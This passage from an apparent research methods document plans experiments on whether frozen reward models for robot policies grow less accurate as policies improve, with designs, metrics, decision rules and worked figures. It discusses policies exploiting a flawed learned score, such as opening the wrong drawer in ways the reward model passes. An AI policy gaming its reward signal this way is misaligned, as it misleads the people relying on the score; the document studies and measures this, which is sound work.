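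With both kinds of reward model, the experiment can answer three questions.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward model on early and late policies | Do errors grow if nobody updates the reward model? |
| Frozen and refreshed reward models on the same late policy | Does updating remove the extra errors? |
| Refreshed reward model on each new policy in turn | Do errors grow even for a team that always updates? |

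Suppose the frozen model passes 10% of the first generation's failures and 30% of the last generation's. If the refreshed model passes 12% of those same late failures, regular retraining solves most of the problem. If it passes 28%, retraining barely helps, and the late failures are probably harder to recognise from video. Both models score the same videos against the same labels, so the difference between them cannot come from the robot, the lighting or the raters.

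The refreshed model must train only on rollouts from earlier generations. If it also trained on the rollouts it has to score, it could do well by memorizing them. Its training labels should come from different raters than the test labels. Otherwise, it could learn the raters' habits and appear more accurate than it is.

The comparison could also be unfair because a reward model retrained on this laboratory's rollouts has learned what the robots, tables and drawers there look like, but the published Robometer has not. The retrained model might therefore do better even if rollouts from newer policies don't help. To separate the two effects, the experimenters could retrain one copy of Robometer on first-generation rollouts and then freeze it, so that its training data includes the laboratory but not the later policies. They should train this copy on as many rollouts as the refreshed model gets,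 since more data could help regardless of which policy produced it.

A team can also update by switching to a newer published reward model. This is closer to what many users do, so it better shows what a typical user would experience. But a newer model may differ in its base model, training data and number of frames all at once, so retraining the same model is better for finding the cause. Both methods can use the same recordings.

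### Several frozen reward models

One frozen reward model might get worse for reasons specific to that model. LIV and Robometer, for example, had different effects on the drawer task, so a laboratory that tested only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion about reward models in general.

Adding more reward models requires computing time but no further robot trials. The drawer study shows one way to compare them. Luo and colleagues gave RoboReward 8B the same eight frames as Robometer. They used RoboReward's average grade, weighted by the probability it assigned to each of the five grades, instead of a single whole grade, which largely avoids ties. They did not pool scores from different reward models, and the frozen-reward experiment should not either, because a score of 0.6 can mean different things in two models.

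At least one of the frozen models should have a different base, since Robometer and RoboReward may make the same errors. The plan should also name one model as the main test. If three reward models each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%.

Each version of the refreshed model can also serve as a frozen model for all later policies, with no extra training. With five policy generations, a version trained on the first can score the second to fifth, and a version trained on the first two can score the third to fifth. If only the older versions make many errors on the fifth generation, they are out of date and need retraining. If all versions make about equally many errors, the fifth generation's failures are harder to score, and a better camera or a contact sensor may help more than newer training data.

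## Which sequence of policies to test

The procedure works with any sequence of policies, but what a rise in the reward model's errors means depends on how the policies came to differ. A *policy family* is the sequence of policies used in a test, and four kinds are realistic.

| Policy family | What it isolates | Useful steps | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one run that trains on the frozen score | Optimisation against the score, though skill rises too | As many as the laboratory saves | Any laboratory that can run reinforcement learning |
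| Policies trained without the score, on growing data or computing | Greater skill, with one architecture and method | About four or five | Any laboratory that can fine-tune a public model |
| Successive releases from one developer | No single cause | Two to five | The developer, while outsiders get fewer versions |
| Different developers' models, in order of success | No single cause | Five in RoboColosseum | Anyone, because the base models are public |

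### Families a laboratory can train itself

Checkpoints from training on the frozen reward model's score, like those in the drawer study, give the most direct test of overoptimisation. The architecture and demonstrations stay the same across checkpoints, so they can't explain a change in errors. But the policy also gets better at the task during training, and these checkpoints alone can't show how much of a rise in errors comes from that improvement.

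These checkpoints should be ordered by training time, unlike those in the other families. Heavy optimisation can make success fall after a peak, so ordering them by success could put the most heavily optimised checkpoint near the start.

The growing-data family of policies is trained without the reward model's score. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, which sorted laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained new models from scratch on the top 30%, 50% and 80% and on the whole set. It trained them with and without *episode metadata*, notes in the prompt about how quickly and how well the robot worked. Performance kept improving with more data when the models had metadata, but without it, more data could make the policy worse because the added demonstrations were of lower quality.

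Quantity and quality changed together in that study. A laboratory could avoid this by collecting 100 demonstrations of each task and fine-tuning a public model on random sets of 12, 25, 50 and 100, with each set containing the smaller ones. Random selection matters because the result depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the most diverse 20% of their data, performance on new tasks fell much further than when they removed a random 20%.

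Saving checkpoints during one imitation-learning run takes fewer resources, but the earliest ones may be useless. Nguyen and colleagues had this problem when an early attempt to fine-tune NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 VLA made too few updates and the model settled on a constant prediction. A robot that ignores its surroundings fails in ways that are easy to score, so using such a checkpoint as the weakest generation would exaggerate any later rise in the reward model's errors.

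### The π releases

Successive releases are closer to what users of a frozen reward model will face. The dates below come mainly from Physical Intelligence's list of releases.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Public weights? | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | First version, with data from many tasks and robots | Yes, since February 2025 | Company robots, ALOHA, DROID Franka |
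| π0.5 | April 2025 | Better performance in unfamiliar homes | Yes, since September 2025 | Company robots, DROID Franka |
| π0.6 | 2025 | More robot data, a newer base model, a larger action module | Apparently not | Company robots |
| π∗0.6 | November 2025 | Reinforcement learning from human success labels | Apparently not | Company robots |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | Memory of earlier frames, goal images, metadata, training on failures | Apparently not | Company robots, including larger UR5e arms |

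Physical Intelligence has compared π0.5 and its successors on its own two-armed robots, so it could run at least four generations under the same conditions. An outside laboratory can download only two generations. It could use newer models through the Pi API, a hosted service that opened in beta in October 2026, but it couldn't be sure of running the same version again a year later.

Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* lists components of the original π0.5 that Physical Intelligence left out of even the public version, including the one that predicts the next subtask. The two public generations may also be a poor test for Robometer and RoboReward, since both reward models were trained on RoboArena rollouts, which may include some from these policies.

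Architecture, data and training method all change between releases, so a trend could have several causes. Suppose Robometer wrongly passed 10% of π0.5's failures and 25% of π0.7's. The rise could be due to π0.7's greater skill or to its speed. Ai and colleagues prompt π0.7 to match a short episode length, at about the 15th percentile of recorded episodes. Eight evenly spaced frames would then capture less of the movement.

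New strategies are another candidate. To put a shirt in a bag, the people who collected the training data held the bag open with one robot arm and inserted the shirt with the other. π0.7 then did the task with a single, larger arm, although it had no data of that arm doing the task. A reward model whose training videos show only the two-armed method might misjudge the new one.

The reward model's errors could also fall from one release to the next. In one of Ai and colleagues' tests, the robot had to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin, the opposite of what its training data showed. π0.7 did this much better than π0.5 and π0.6. Reward models are bad at recognising wrong placements, so a release that makes fewer of them could be easier to score. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π∗0.6* that most of that policy's remaining failures in assembling boxes came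 from running out of time. An unfinished box should be fairly easy for a reward model to recognise.

π∗0.6 brings a further complication because a learned scorer helped to train it. People label each attempt a success or failure, and a *value function* learns to predict how many steps remain before success. Actions that lead to better progress than the value function expected get a positive mark, and the policy learns to produce actions with that mark. Amin and colleagues retrain the value function on newly labelled rollouts in every round. It is therefore closer to a refreshed reward model than a frozen one, and the human labels should limit how far its mistakes can spread.

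π0.7 learned partly from π∗0.6's rollouts, so it may have picked up some effects of that training by imitation. Physical Intelligence could check this with a model it already has. Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without any rollouts from earlier policy evaluations, and it performed worse. If a reward model made similar errors on both versions at similar levels of success, the inherited behaviour would probably matter little.

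### GR00T and models from other developers

The GR00T line gives outsiders more versions to test. *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* presents the first, from March 2025, which was trained on human videos, real and simulated robot data, and synthetic data. NVIDIA demonstrated it on the Fourier GR-1 and 1X humanoids. Versions N1.5 and N1.6 followed, and NVIDIA's documentation for N1.7 still links to both.

NVIDIA (2026) released N1.7 in early access on 17 April, with public weights and a licence for commercial use. The changes include finer control of robot fingers and, according to NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* announcement, reasoning about tasks and subtasks. CodeForGeek's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7 and Newton 1.4 Explained* reports that N1.7 was in general release by 28 July. NVIDIA has previewed N2, which has a different architecture and is planned for the end of 2026.

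To compare these versions on one robot, a laboratory would have to fine-tune each of them on the same demonstrations, which makes the training recipe another possible cause of any trend. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned all of N1.7 for most robots, but for the SO-101 arm they followed the default recipe and left the model's vision-language part unchanged. N1.7 came first only on the SO-101, and either the robot or the recipe could be the reason.

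Using models from different developers makes the causes even harder to separate. The five VLAs in RoboColosseum were fine-tuned on the same data, but they differ in size, architecture and earlier training. With only five models, one that fails in an unusual way could create or hide a trend.

### Stronger on which tasks?

This table ranks the five fine-tuned policies by the average progress that Nguyen and colleagues measured on each robot. A policy that is newer or ranks higher on a public leaderboard isn't necessarily stronger for this experiment.

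| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 16 |

*Kendall's W* measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For *m* rankings of *n* policies,

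W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* adds up the squared differences between each policy's sum of ranks and the average sum. The average here is 12, so *S* is 16 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 16, or 38, and W is 0.24.

These rankings agree no better than chance would predict, though Nguyen and colleagues call the agreement weak. Random rankings have an average W of 1/*m*, or 0.25 for four robots. Without the humanoid, on which no policy completed a task, W rises to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings. Each robot also had its own five tasks, so the disagreement may come from the tasks as much as from the robots.

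Between the Open Track and the Fine-tune Track, π0.5 rose from fifth to first on the Franka arm, and G0.5 fell from second to fifth. Across the three robots used in both tracks, 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept the same order, compared with 15 expected by chance. The tracks used different tasks, measures and starting checkpoints, so "π0.5" refers to different weights in each.

Even on one robot, two policies with similar average success can fail at different tasks. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened the drawer in all 25 trials but never put the marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 22 of 25 trials. Their average success rates on these two tasks are 50% and 44%. A reward model's error rates could differ between the two policies just because they fail at different tasks.

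The pilot trials that set the order should therefore use the same robot, tasks and fine-tuned weights as the test. Ideally, each generation improves on every task, so that a change in the mix of failed tasks can't produce the trend. The growing-data family is most likely to meet this condition. A release that is only faster should not count as a new generation. In Amin and colleagues' T-shirt and shorts test, for example, the first round of reinforcement learning raised success above 90%, and the second mainly increased speed.

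### General AI agents as a separate branch

The three general AI agents in RoboColosseum's Open Track were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. Across 901 comparisons between an agent and a VLA on the same task, the agent made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 made 12.1 percentage points more progress than the VLAs it faced, GPT-6 Astra made 11.0 points more, and Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

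It would be better to keep these agents in a separate series from VLAs, even though their success rates alone would allow combining them, because they control the robot very differently. The arm completes each movement before the agent chooses the next one. A trial allows at most 30 decisions, and the agent can end it early by reporting that the task is done or that it gives up.

A video of an agent may show long pauses or an arm that stops halfway through a task. Reward models trained mostly on smooth demonstrations could score such videos too low, or could treat a deliberate stop as completion. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

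This difference makes agents useful as a control. An agent that succeeds about as often as one of the VLAs on the test's tasks moves in unfamiliar ways but is no stronger. If the reward model makes many more errors on the agent's rollouts than on that VLA's, then unfamiliar movement alone can raise the error rate.

An agent should not score its own attempts, though, so an experiment that uses GPT-6 Astra as an extra reward model should not also test it as a policy. When GPT-6 Astra reports that a task is done, it has already judged from the camera images that the attempt succeeded. If that judgment was wrong, it may well make the same mistake when it scores a video of the attempt.

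Successive versions of one agent could also form their own family. Only the underlying model would change, while the instructions, cameras and control program stayed the same, so the comparison would be cleaner than with most robot releases. This would require the provider to keep the old versions available.

### A two-by-two design

A two-by-two design can separate the effect of greater skill from the effect of training on the score, which no single family fully does. The laboratory takes a weak policy and a strong one, neither of which has trained on a reward model's score, and makes two copies of each. It trains one copy of each policy on the frozen reward model's score and the other on success labels from people. All four copies get the same number of training attempts.

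Amin and colleagues' method would suit this design because its reward depends on a single success label for each attempt. The frozen reward model's pass-or-fail output could replace the human label without changing the rest of the procedure. A laboratory without access to π∗0.6 would have to adapt the method to a public model.

After training, all four policies attempt the same tasks, and independent judges label the results. This table gives invented false positive rates for four possible explanations.

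| Cause of extra errors | Weak, human labels | Weak, frozen score | Strong, human labels | Strong, frozen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater skill only | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Training on the score only | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Both, with separate effects | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Training on the score, but only for a strong policy | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Testing only the first and last policies would show the same rise, from 10% to 30%, in every row. The two middle columns distinguish the explanations, because training on the score can't cause a rise in the strong policy trained on human labels, and greater initial skill can't cause one in the weak policy trained on the score.

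To check whether strong policies exploit the score more, the experimenter compares the effect of score training on the two starting policies:

difference = (strong, score − strong, human) − (weak, score − weak, human).

In the third row this is (30 − 20) − (20 − 10), or zero, so score training adds the same number of errors to both policies. In the last row it is (30 − 10) − (10 − 10), or 20 percentage points. That result would support the view that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more effectively. Gao and colleagues did not find this effect in their small comparison of language models.

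The drawer policies that Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer's score and on true completion already provide the half of this design that starts from a weak policy. The design still needs a matching pair that starts from a strong policy.

The strong policy must still fail often enough to learn from its mistakes and to give the reward model failures to score. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. These new tasks and combinations would work better here.

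This design doesn't show whether the reward model makes more errors on more skilled policies because their movements are unfamiliar or because their failures look more like success. The comparison with a refreshed reward model can help separate these causes.

### Matching the family to the question

A laboratory that can test only one family should probably choose policies trained on increasing amounts of data. It is the best test of the main question, whether a frozen reward model makes more errors as policies improve without being trained on its score. The main drawback is that policies with one architecture may never show the new behaviour that a later foundation model brings.

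A team that plans to use the score as a reward should test checkpoints from its own training run and compare them with a second run on human labels. If it also wants to know whether the danger grows with a stronger starting policy, it needs the full two-by-two design.

Testing successive releases suits a company that expects to replace its policy every few months and wants to keep the same reward model. If the reward model's errors rise, the company can act without knowing the cause, for example by checking more rollouts by hand after each update. Physical Intelligence is best placed to run this test on the π line, while outsiders would do better with GR00T.

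Testing policies from different developers suits a leaderboard organiser, who has to score whatever people submit. Organisers mainly need to know whether the reward model's errors differ enough between policies to change their ranking. They don't need an ordered series to find this out.

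## What result would count as a widening gap

A *widening gap* means that a reward model's errors in judging policies grow as the policies get stronger. Some common measures can't show this reliably because they change whenever a policy improves, even if the reward model scores every kind of attempt the same way as before.

### Average score minus success rate

The most obvious measure of the gap is the share of rollouts the reward model passes minus the share that actually succeed. Suppose a reward model passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures, regardless of the policy.

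| True success rate | Share passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | +14 points |
| 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| 80% | 76% | −4 points |

The reward model appears to go from overrating policies to slightly underrating them, although neither of its error rates has changed. If *s* is the true success rate, the difference is

(false positive rate × (1 − *s*)) − ((1 − true positive rate) × *s*).

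The first part counts failures that the reward model wrongly passes, and the second counts successes that it misses. A better policy fails less and succeeds more, so the first part minus the second falls.

This measure can also hide a real decline. If the false positive rate had doubled to 40% by the time the policy reached 80% success, the reward model would pass 80% of rollouts, so the difference would be zero and the reward model would look perfectly accurate.

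The drawer study shows the same problem with real scores. In simulation, the average Robometer score was about 15 points above the success rate for the starting policy, 18 points above it after training on Robometer, and 7 points above it after training on true completion. By this measure, Robometer was about twice as accurate on the completion-trained policies as on the starting policy. Yet wrong-drawer openings, which Robometer badly overrates, made up a larger share of those policies' failures.

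For some reward models, the subtraction is meaningless. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that comparisons between pairs of answers determine a reward only up to a constant. Adding 0.3 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so the average can't be compared with a success rate. Robometer's success probability avoids this problem because it comes from a separate output trained to mark completion.

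Statisticians have a correction for the effect of the success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers:

true success rate = (share passed − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the last row of the table, this gives (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 80%, which is correct. But the correction needs both error rates for the policy being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of reusing error rates measured on one model's answers for another's. The formula's denominator, known as *Youden's J*, measures how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones. On a set of biology questions, two graders each had a J about 0.3 lower for one model's answers than for the other's. Reusing the error rates produced a confident estimate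 that the better model was worse.

A team takes the same risk if it measures a frozen reward model's error rates on its first policy and then applies the correction to later policies. The correction assumes that the error rates have stayed the same, but the experiment is supposed to find out whether they have.

### AUROC and the mix of failures

AUROC, the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, does not depend directly on how often the policy succeeds. It does depend on what kinds of failure the policy produces. Luo and colleagues show this by splitting failures into wrong-object failures and all others:

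AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures).

Here λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The formula holds because a randomly chosen failure is a wrong-object failure with probability λ.

For the starting drawer policy in simulation, Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures, barely better than guessing, and 0.914 against all other failures. Wrong-object failures were 72 of the 424 failures, so the overall AUROC was 0.850. The table below keeps both AUROCs fixed and changes only the mix of failures, to match the policies after training, so its last two rows are illustrations, not measurements.

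| Policy | Wrong-object share of failures | AUROC against all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 0.850 |
| Trained on true completion | 23% | 0.829 |
| Trained on Robometer | 34% | 0.785 |

In this calculation, the reward model separates successes from each kind of failure exactly as well as before, although a drop from 0.850 to 0.785 would look like a loss of its ability to recognise success. Holding that separation fixed is a reasonable simplification, because when Luo and colleagues pooled the starting policy's attempts with those of six trained policies, the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.583, within the margin of error of the original 0.539.

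### Calibration and ranking

A reward model is *calibrated* if its scores match observed success rates, so that rollouts scored near 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time. Wan and colleagues recommend checking this separately for each range of scores. Calibration matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability, but it changes with the policy's success rate.

With the 90% and 20% rates used above, a rollout that passes has a 53% chance of being a real success if the policy succeeds 20% of the time, and a 95% chance if the policy succeeds 80% of the time. A score calibrated for the weak policy would therefore be much too low for the strong one.

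The same effect would distort a test that Wan and colleagues propose for training runs. At each checkpoint, a panel of other reward models rechecks the rollouts that passed and reports how many it rejects. Even a panel that never made a mistake would reject 47% of the weak policy's passes and 5% of the strong policy's, so the falling rejection rate would be weak evidence of whether the original reward model had changed.

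Another option is to count how many pairs of policy generations the reward model ranks in the wrong order. This is the most relevant measure for a leaderboard, but it can miss a very large rise in errors when the generations' success rates are far apart. Suppose that the success rate rises from 40% to 80%, and that the reward model passes 90% of successes throughout and 10% of failures at first. It passes 42% of the early rollouts. It passes at least 72% of the late ones from the successes alone, so the order would still be right even if it passed every late failure.

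### The confirmed-gain ratio

Wan and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a policy's gain is real when the policy was trained on a reward model's score. They divide its gain on a panel of other reward models by its gain on the model used in training. A ratio of 1 means that the two gains are equal, and 0 means that the panel shows no gain. They advise reporting both gains as well, because the ratio is unstable when the gain on the training model is small.

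Replacing the panel with independently measured success would give a more direct test. The drawer results allow this calculation for two starting policies.

| Starting policy | Reward used in training | Gain in success rate | Gain in average Robometer score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on a learned reward | Robometer | 0.102 | 0.137 | 0.74 |
| Never trained on a learned reward | True completion | 0.139 | 0.062 | 2.2 |
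| Earlier exposure to both reward models | Robometer | 0.084 | 0.061 | 1.4 |
| Earlier exposure to both reward models | True completion | 0.133 | 0.056 | 2.4 |

The two gains are in different units, so a ratio of 1 has no special meaning. With the average scores from before training, turning an ordinary failure (0.18) into a success (0.64) adds 1 to the count of successes but only 0.46 to the total score, a ratio of about 2.2. A ratio of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that about three-quarters of the gain was real, or 1.4 that all of it was, as the completion rows also show.

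The ratio therefore needs a control, which is the same policy trained for the same time on true success. Training on Robometer produced about a third as much success per unit of score as the control in the first pair of rows, and a little over half as much in the second.

Even with a control, the ratio is imprecise. In the second row, the score gain has a margin of error of 0.034, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5 even if the success gain were exactly 0.139. The ratio is a useful extra measure for checkpoints trained on the score, but it can't show whether a policy's remaining failures have become harder to recognise.

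### The proposed measure and decision rule

The main measure proposed here is the rise in the false positive rate from the first policy generation to the last, on matched tasks. The experimenters calculate this rise for each task, then average across tasks with equal weight, so drawer tasks can't dominate the result just because the last generation fails mostly on drawers.

A task contributes only if both generations fail at it often enough to give a usable rate. The plan should state the minimum number of failures in advance.

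Unlike AUROC, the false positive rate measures the mistake that does the most damage when a robot relies on the score to detect failures, and it uses the threshold a user would. The experimenters should also report the true positive rate. If both rates rise together, all the scores may simply have drifted upwards, and a higher threshold might solve the problem. If only the false positive rate rises, a higher threshold will probably reject more real successes too.

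The verdict depends on a *margin*, the smallest rise that would matter in practice, and on the 95% interval for the measured rise.

- If the whole interval is above the margin, the gap is widening.
- If the whole interval is below the margin, the reward model is keeping pace.
- If the interval includes the margin, the result is undecided.

The table shows one invented example of each verdict, with a margin of 10 percentage points. For simplicity, the failures in these examples are independent and spread evenly over the tasks. Real failures on the same task tend to resemble each other, which would make the intervals wider.

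| Failures passed, first generation | Failures passed, last generation | Rise | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 20 points | 12 to 28 | Widening |
| 20 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 2 points | −4 to 8 | Keeping pace |
| 20 of 200 | 8 of 40 | 10 points | −1 to 25 | Undecided |

A very good policy is likely to produce the result in the last row because it has few failures. The false positive rate may have doubled or stayed the same. Without the third verdict, an experimenter might report "no significant rise", and readers could take that as evidence that the reward model is safe to keep.

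The reward model can be "keeping pace" even if its errors have increased. With enough rollouts, the interval for the increase might run from 2 to 8 points, showing a real rise that is still smaller than the experimenters had decided would matter.

Luo and colleagues used a similar rule, with a margin of zero, for the robot trials in the drawer study. Before the first trial, they decided to count wrong-object failures as amplified if the whole interval for the difference between the two kinds of training was above zero. The difference was 14.2 points, with an interval from about 4 to 25, which met this criterion. With a margin of 10 points, the result would have been undecided.

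An earlier comparison on the same robot shows why the size of a difference is not enough. Wrong-object failures rose 15 points after training on Robometer, from 22.5% to 37.5%. This increase was slightly larger than in the main trials, but the evidence for it was much weaker because each policy made only 40 attempts and the interval ran from about −5 to 34 points.

The right margin depends on how the reward model is used. Suppose a team filters training data and can accept one failure in every ten rollouts that pass. If its policy succeeds 80% of the time and the reward model passes 90% of successes, the team can tolerate a false positive rate of up to 40%. If the rate starts at 10%, the margin could be 30 points. A robot that uses the score to decide whether to retry needs a stricter limit. In the test with a deliberately corrupted success detector, the robot system coped with an error rate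 of 10% but not 30%, so a margin of 20 points would probably be too large for that use.

### Whether near misses should count

Suppose the false positive rate rises by 20 points because the weak policy's failures were mostly fumbles, while the strong policy's failures mostly leave the laptop lid open by a centimetre. Does that count as a widening gap?

On one view, the gap has not widened if the reward model passes more of the strong policy's failures only because more of them are near misses, which are harder to judge. If it passes 40% of near misses from both policies, it is equally accurate on both. A fair comparison would test near misses and fumbles separately.

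The other answer is that users need the reward model to catch the failures their policy produces. If the robot no longer fumbles, knowing that the reward model would still catch fumbles doesn't help them much.

Evidence from language models suggests that this disagreement will matter in practice. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check answers from all 15. As in the frozen-reward experiment, each checker stays the same while the strength of the models it checks varies. Checkers caught a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger models, and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones.

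Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that checkers caught. The stronger models' mistakes therefore seem to have been harder to spot because they were more convincing, not just because the models failed on harder problems. It is unknown whether robot failures follow the same pattern, since a plausible argument and a nearly closed lid mislead in different ways.

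*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong answer its own probability of passing a check, instead of one rate for all. Suppose that a reward model passes 10% of failures overall. If every failure has a 10% chance of passing and each check is independent, only 0.1% will pass three checks. But if one failure in ten is a near miss that always passes, and the rest never do, 10% will get through however many times the check is repeated. The paper concludes that researchers must measure errors on the generating model's own mistakes, not on artificial ones or those of another model. For robots, this is a reason to count near misses.

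### The same dispute in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent a test's accuracy if it includes too narrow a range of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests most often misclassify people whose true condition is close to the diagnostic cut-off, so a test looks less accurate in a group with many borderline patients. They simulated two populations in which the disease was equally common, and 5% of healthy people tested positive in the population with many people near the cut-off, compared with 1% in the population with few.

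The differences can be much larger in practice. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. The false positive rate was 6% among women attending routine screening and 40% among those referred to a clinic after an earlier abnormal result.

Part of that difference arose because the people reading the slides knew each woman's medical history. When two pathologists read the slides without that information and settled any disagreements, the rates were 8% and 23%, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 15. The remaining difference probably reflects the patients more than the readers, and it would still matter to a doctor in a referral clinic.

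*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* distinguishes variation in a test's sensitivity caused by flawed study design from variation caused by true differences between populations. The robot experiment could have both. Matching the tasks removes one design flaw, but if the strong policy fails differently on the same tasks, that is a true difference between the populations.

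Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because some of these differences are real. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives a similar reason, that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is still valid for that group. Likewise, a reward model's false positive rate measured on fumbles is accurate for fumbles, but it may not apply to the next policy.

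Leaving out near misses would not solve the problem either. To demonstrate the bias this introduces, *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* deliberately removed 241 borderline samples from a set of 856. A robot test set of only clean successes and obvious fumbles would have the same bias, even if every label were correct.

### Reporting both comparisons

Medical reporting guidelines ask researchers to describe how severe the patients' disease was and to give accuracy for separate groups. The robot equivalent is to report the overall rise in the false positive rate and then divide it into two parts. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the first generation's failures and the reward model passes a fraction *f*ₖ of them, and *w*′ₖ and *f*′ₖ are the same quantities for the last generation, then

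total rise = Σ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ)*f*ₖ + Σ *w*′ₖ(*f*′ₖ − *f*ₖ).

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of failures, and the second is the change in accuracy on failures of the same kind. In this invented example, two possible versions of the last generation have the same overall rate for opposite reasons.

| Policy | Near misses as share of failures | Near misses passed | Other failures passed | All failures passed |
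|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 20% | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Last generation, different mix | 60% | 40% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Last generation, lower accuracy | 20% | 65% | 15% | 25% |

In the middle row, the reward model is as accurate on each kind of failure as before, and the whole 15-point rise comes from the change in the mix of failures. More near misses in the training data, or a closer camera, might help. In the bottom row, the mix is unchanged but the reward model is less accurate than before on familiar kinds of failure, perhaps because the new policy moves in an unfamiliar way.

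The drawer study suggests how much the mix of failures could affect the false positive rate. In a separate batch of simulated attempts, Robometer's 0.6 threshold passed 89% of wrong-drawer openings but only about 2% of other failures. If those rates held for the main simulated policies, the false positive rate would be about 17% for the starting policy, 22% after training on true completion and 32% after training on Robometer. These rates are illustrative because they combine error rates from one set of policies with failures from another. The rise of about 5 points after completion training would be below a 10-point margin, but a verdict would require an interval around that estimate.

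The verdict should be based on the overall rise, with the two parts used to explain it. A verdict based only on like failures would depend too much on how the experimenters define "like". They could, for example, divide near misses into lids open by 1 cm, 5 mm and 1 mm, and with narrow enough categories, almost any rise would count as a change in the mix. The experimenters should therefore define a few kinds of failure before collecting data, using the checklists or measurements already needed for judging success. Readers who think only like failures should count can then use the second sum.

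### How many generations make a trend

Two generations are enough to apply the decision rule but not to show that errors rise with skill in general, because something specific to the later policy, such as an unusual way of gripping objects, could make it hard to score.

Testing more generations makes it less likely that error rates will rise with skill by chance. If error rates were unrelated to skill, and no two were equal, three generations would still show error rising with skill one time in 6. The chance is one in 24, or about 4%, for four generations and one in 120 for five. Four is therefore the smallest number for which a perfect order would meet the usual 5% standard of evidence. Five is better because the result could still meet that standard if noise swapped one neighbouring pair. The chance that five generations are in perfect order, or have just one such swap, is also about 4%.

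This reasoning treats the generations as separate cases, but checkpoints from one training run build on each other. In the warm-start drawer study, wrong-object failures were 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points above the starting level after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training. Four rises in a row would happen one time in 16 even if each step were equally likely to go up or down. The trend is more convincing because Luo and colleagues averaged it over five separate training runs. For this kind of policy family, repeating the run is more useful than saving extra checkpoints.

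The trend should only support the main verdict. False positive rates of 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 14% would increase with each policy generation, but a total rise of 4 percentage points might be too small to matter.

### If only the frozen model gets worse

If the frozen reward model's errors rise by more than the margin but the refreshed model's do not, the gap is widening only for teams that leave their reward model unchanged. This result would also count against the idea that strong policies' failures are too subtle to recognise from video.

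That conclusion requires a verdict of "keeping pace" for the refreshed model, and an undecided result is not enough. If the interval for the frozen model's rise is 12 to 28 points and the refreshed model's is −1 to 25, the refreshed model could be getting worse just as quickly. The experimenters should then compare the two models directly on the last generation's failures, which may be precise enough to detect a difference that the separate intervals do not establish.

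Evaluators should also check that the refreshed model hasn't just become stricter. Suppose the frozen model passes 30% of late failures and 90% of late successes, while the refreshed model passes 12% and 60%. Raising the frozen model's threshold might have had the same effect without retraining. AUROC can help check this because both models score the same successes and the same mix of failures. If the refreshed model's AUROC is clearly higher, it has become better at telling successes from failures.

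## How many trials it needs and what they cost

The false positive rate is a share of failed rollouts, so only failures count towards measuring it. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time gives 70 failures in every 100 rollouts, and one that succeeds 95% of the time gives five. The same test therefore needs more rollouts, and costs more, as policies improve.

### How many failures

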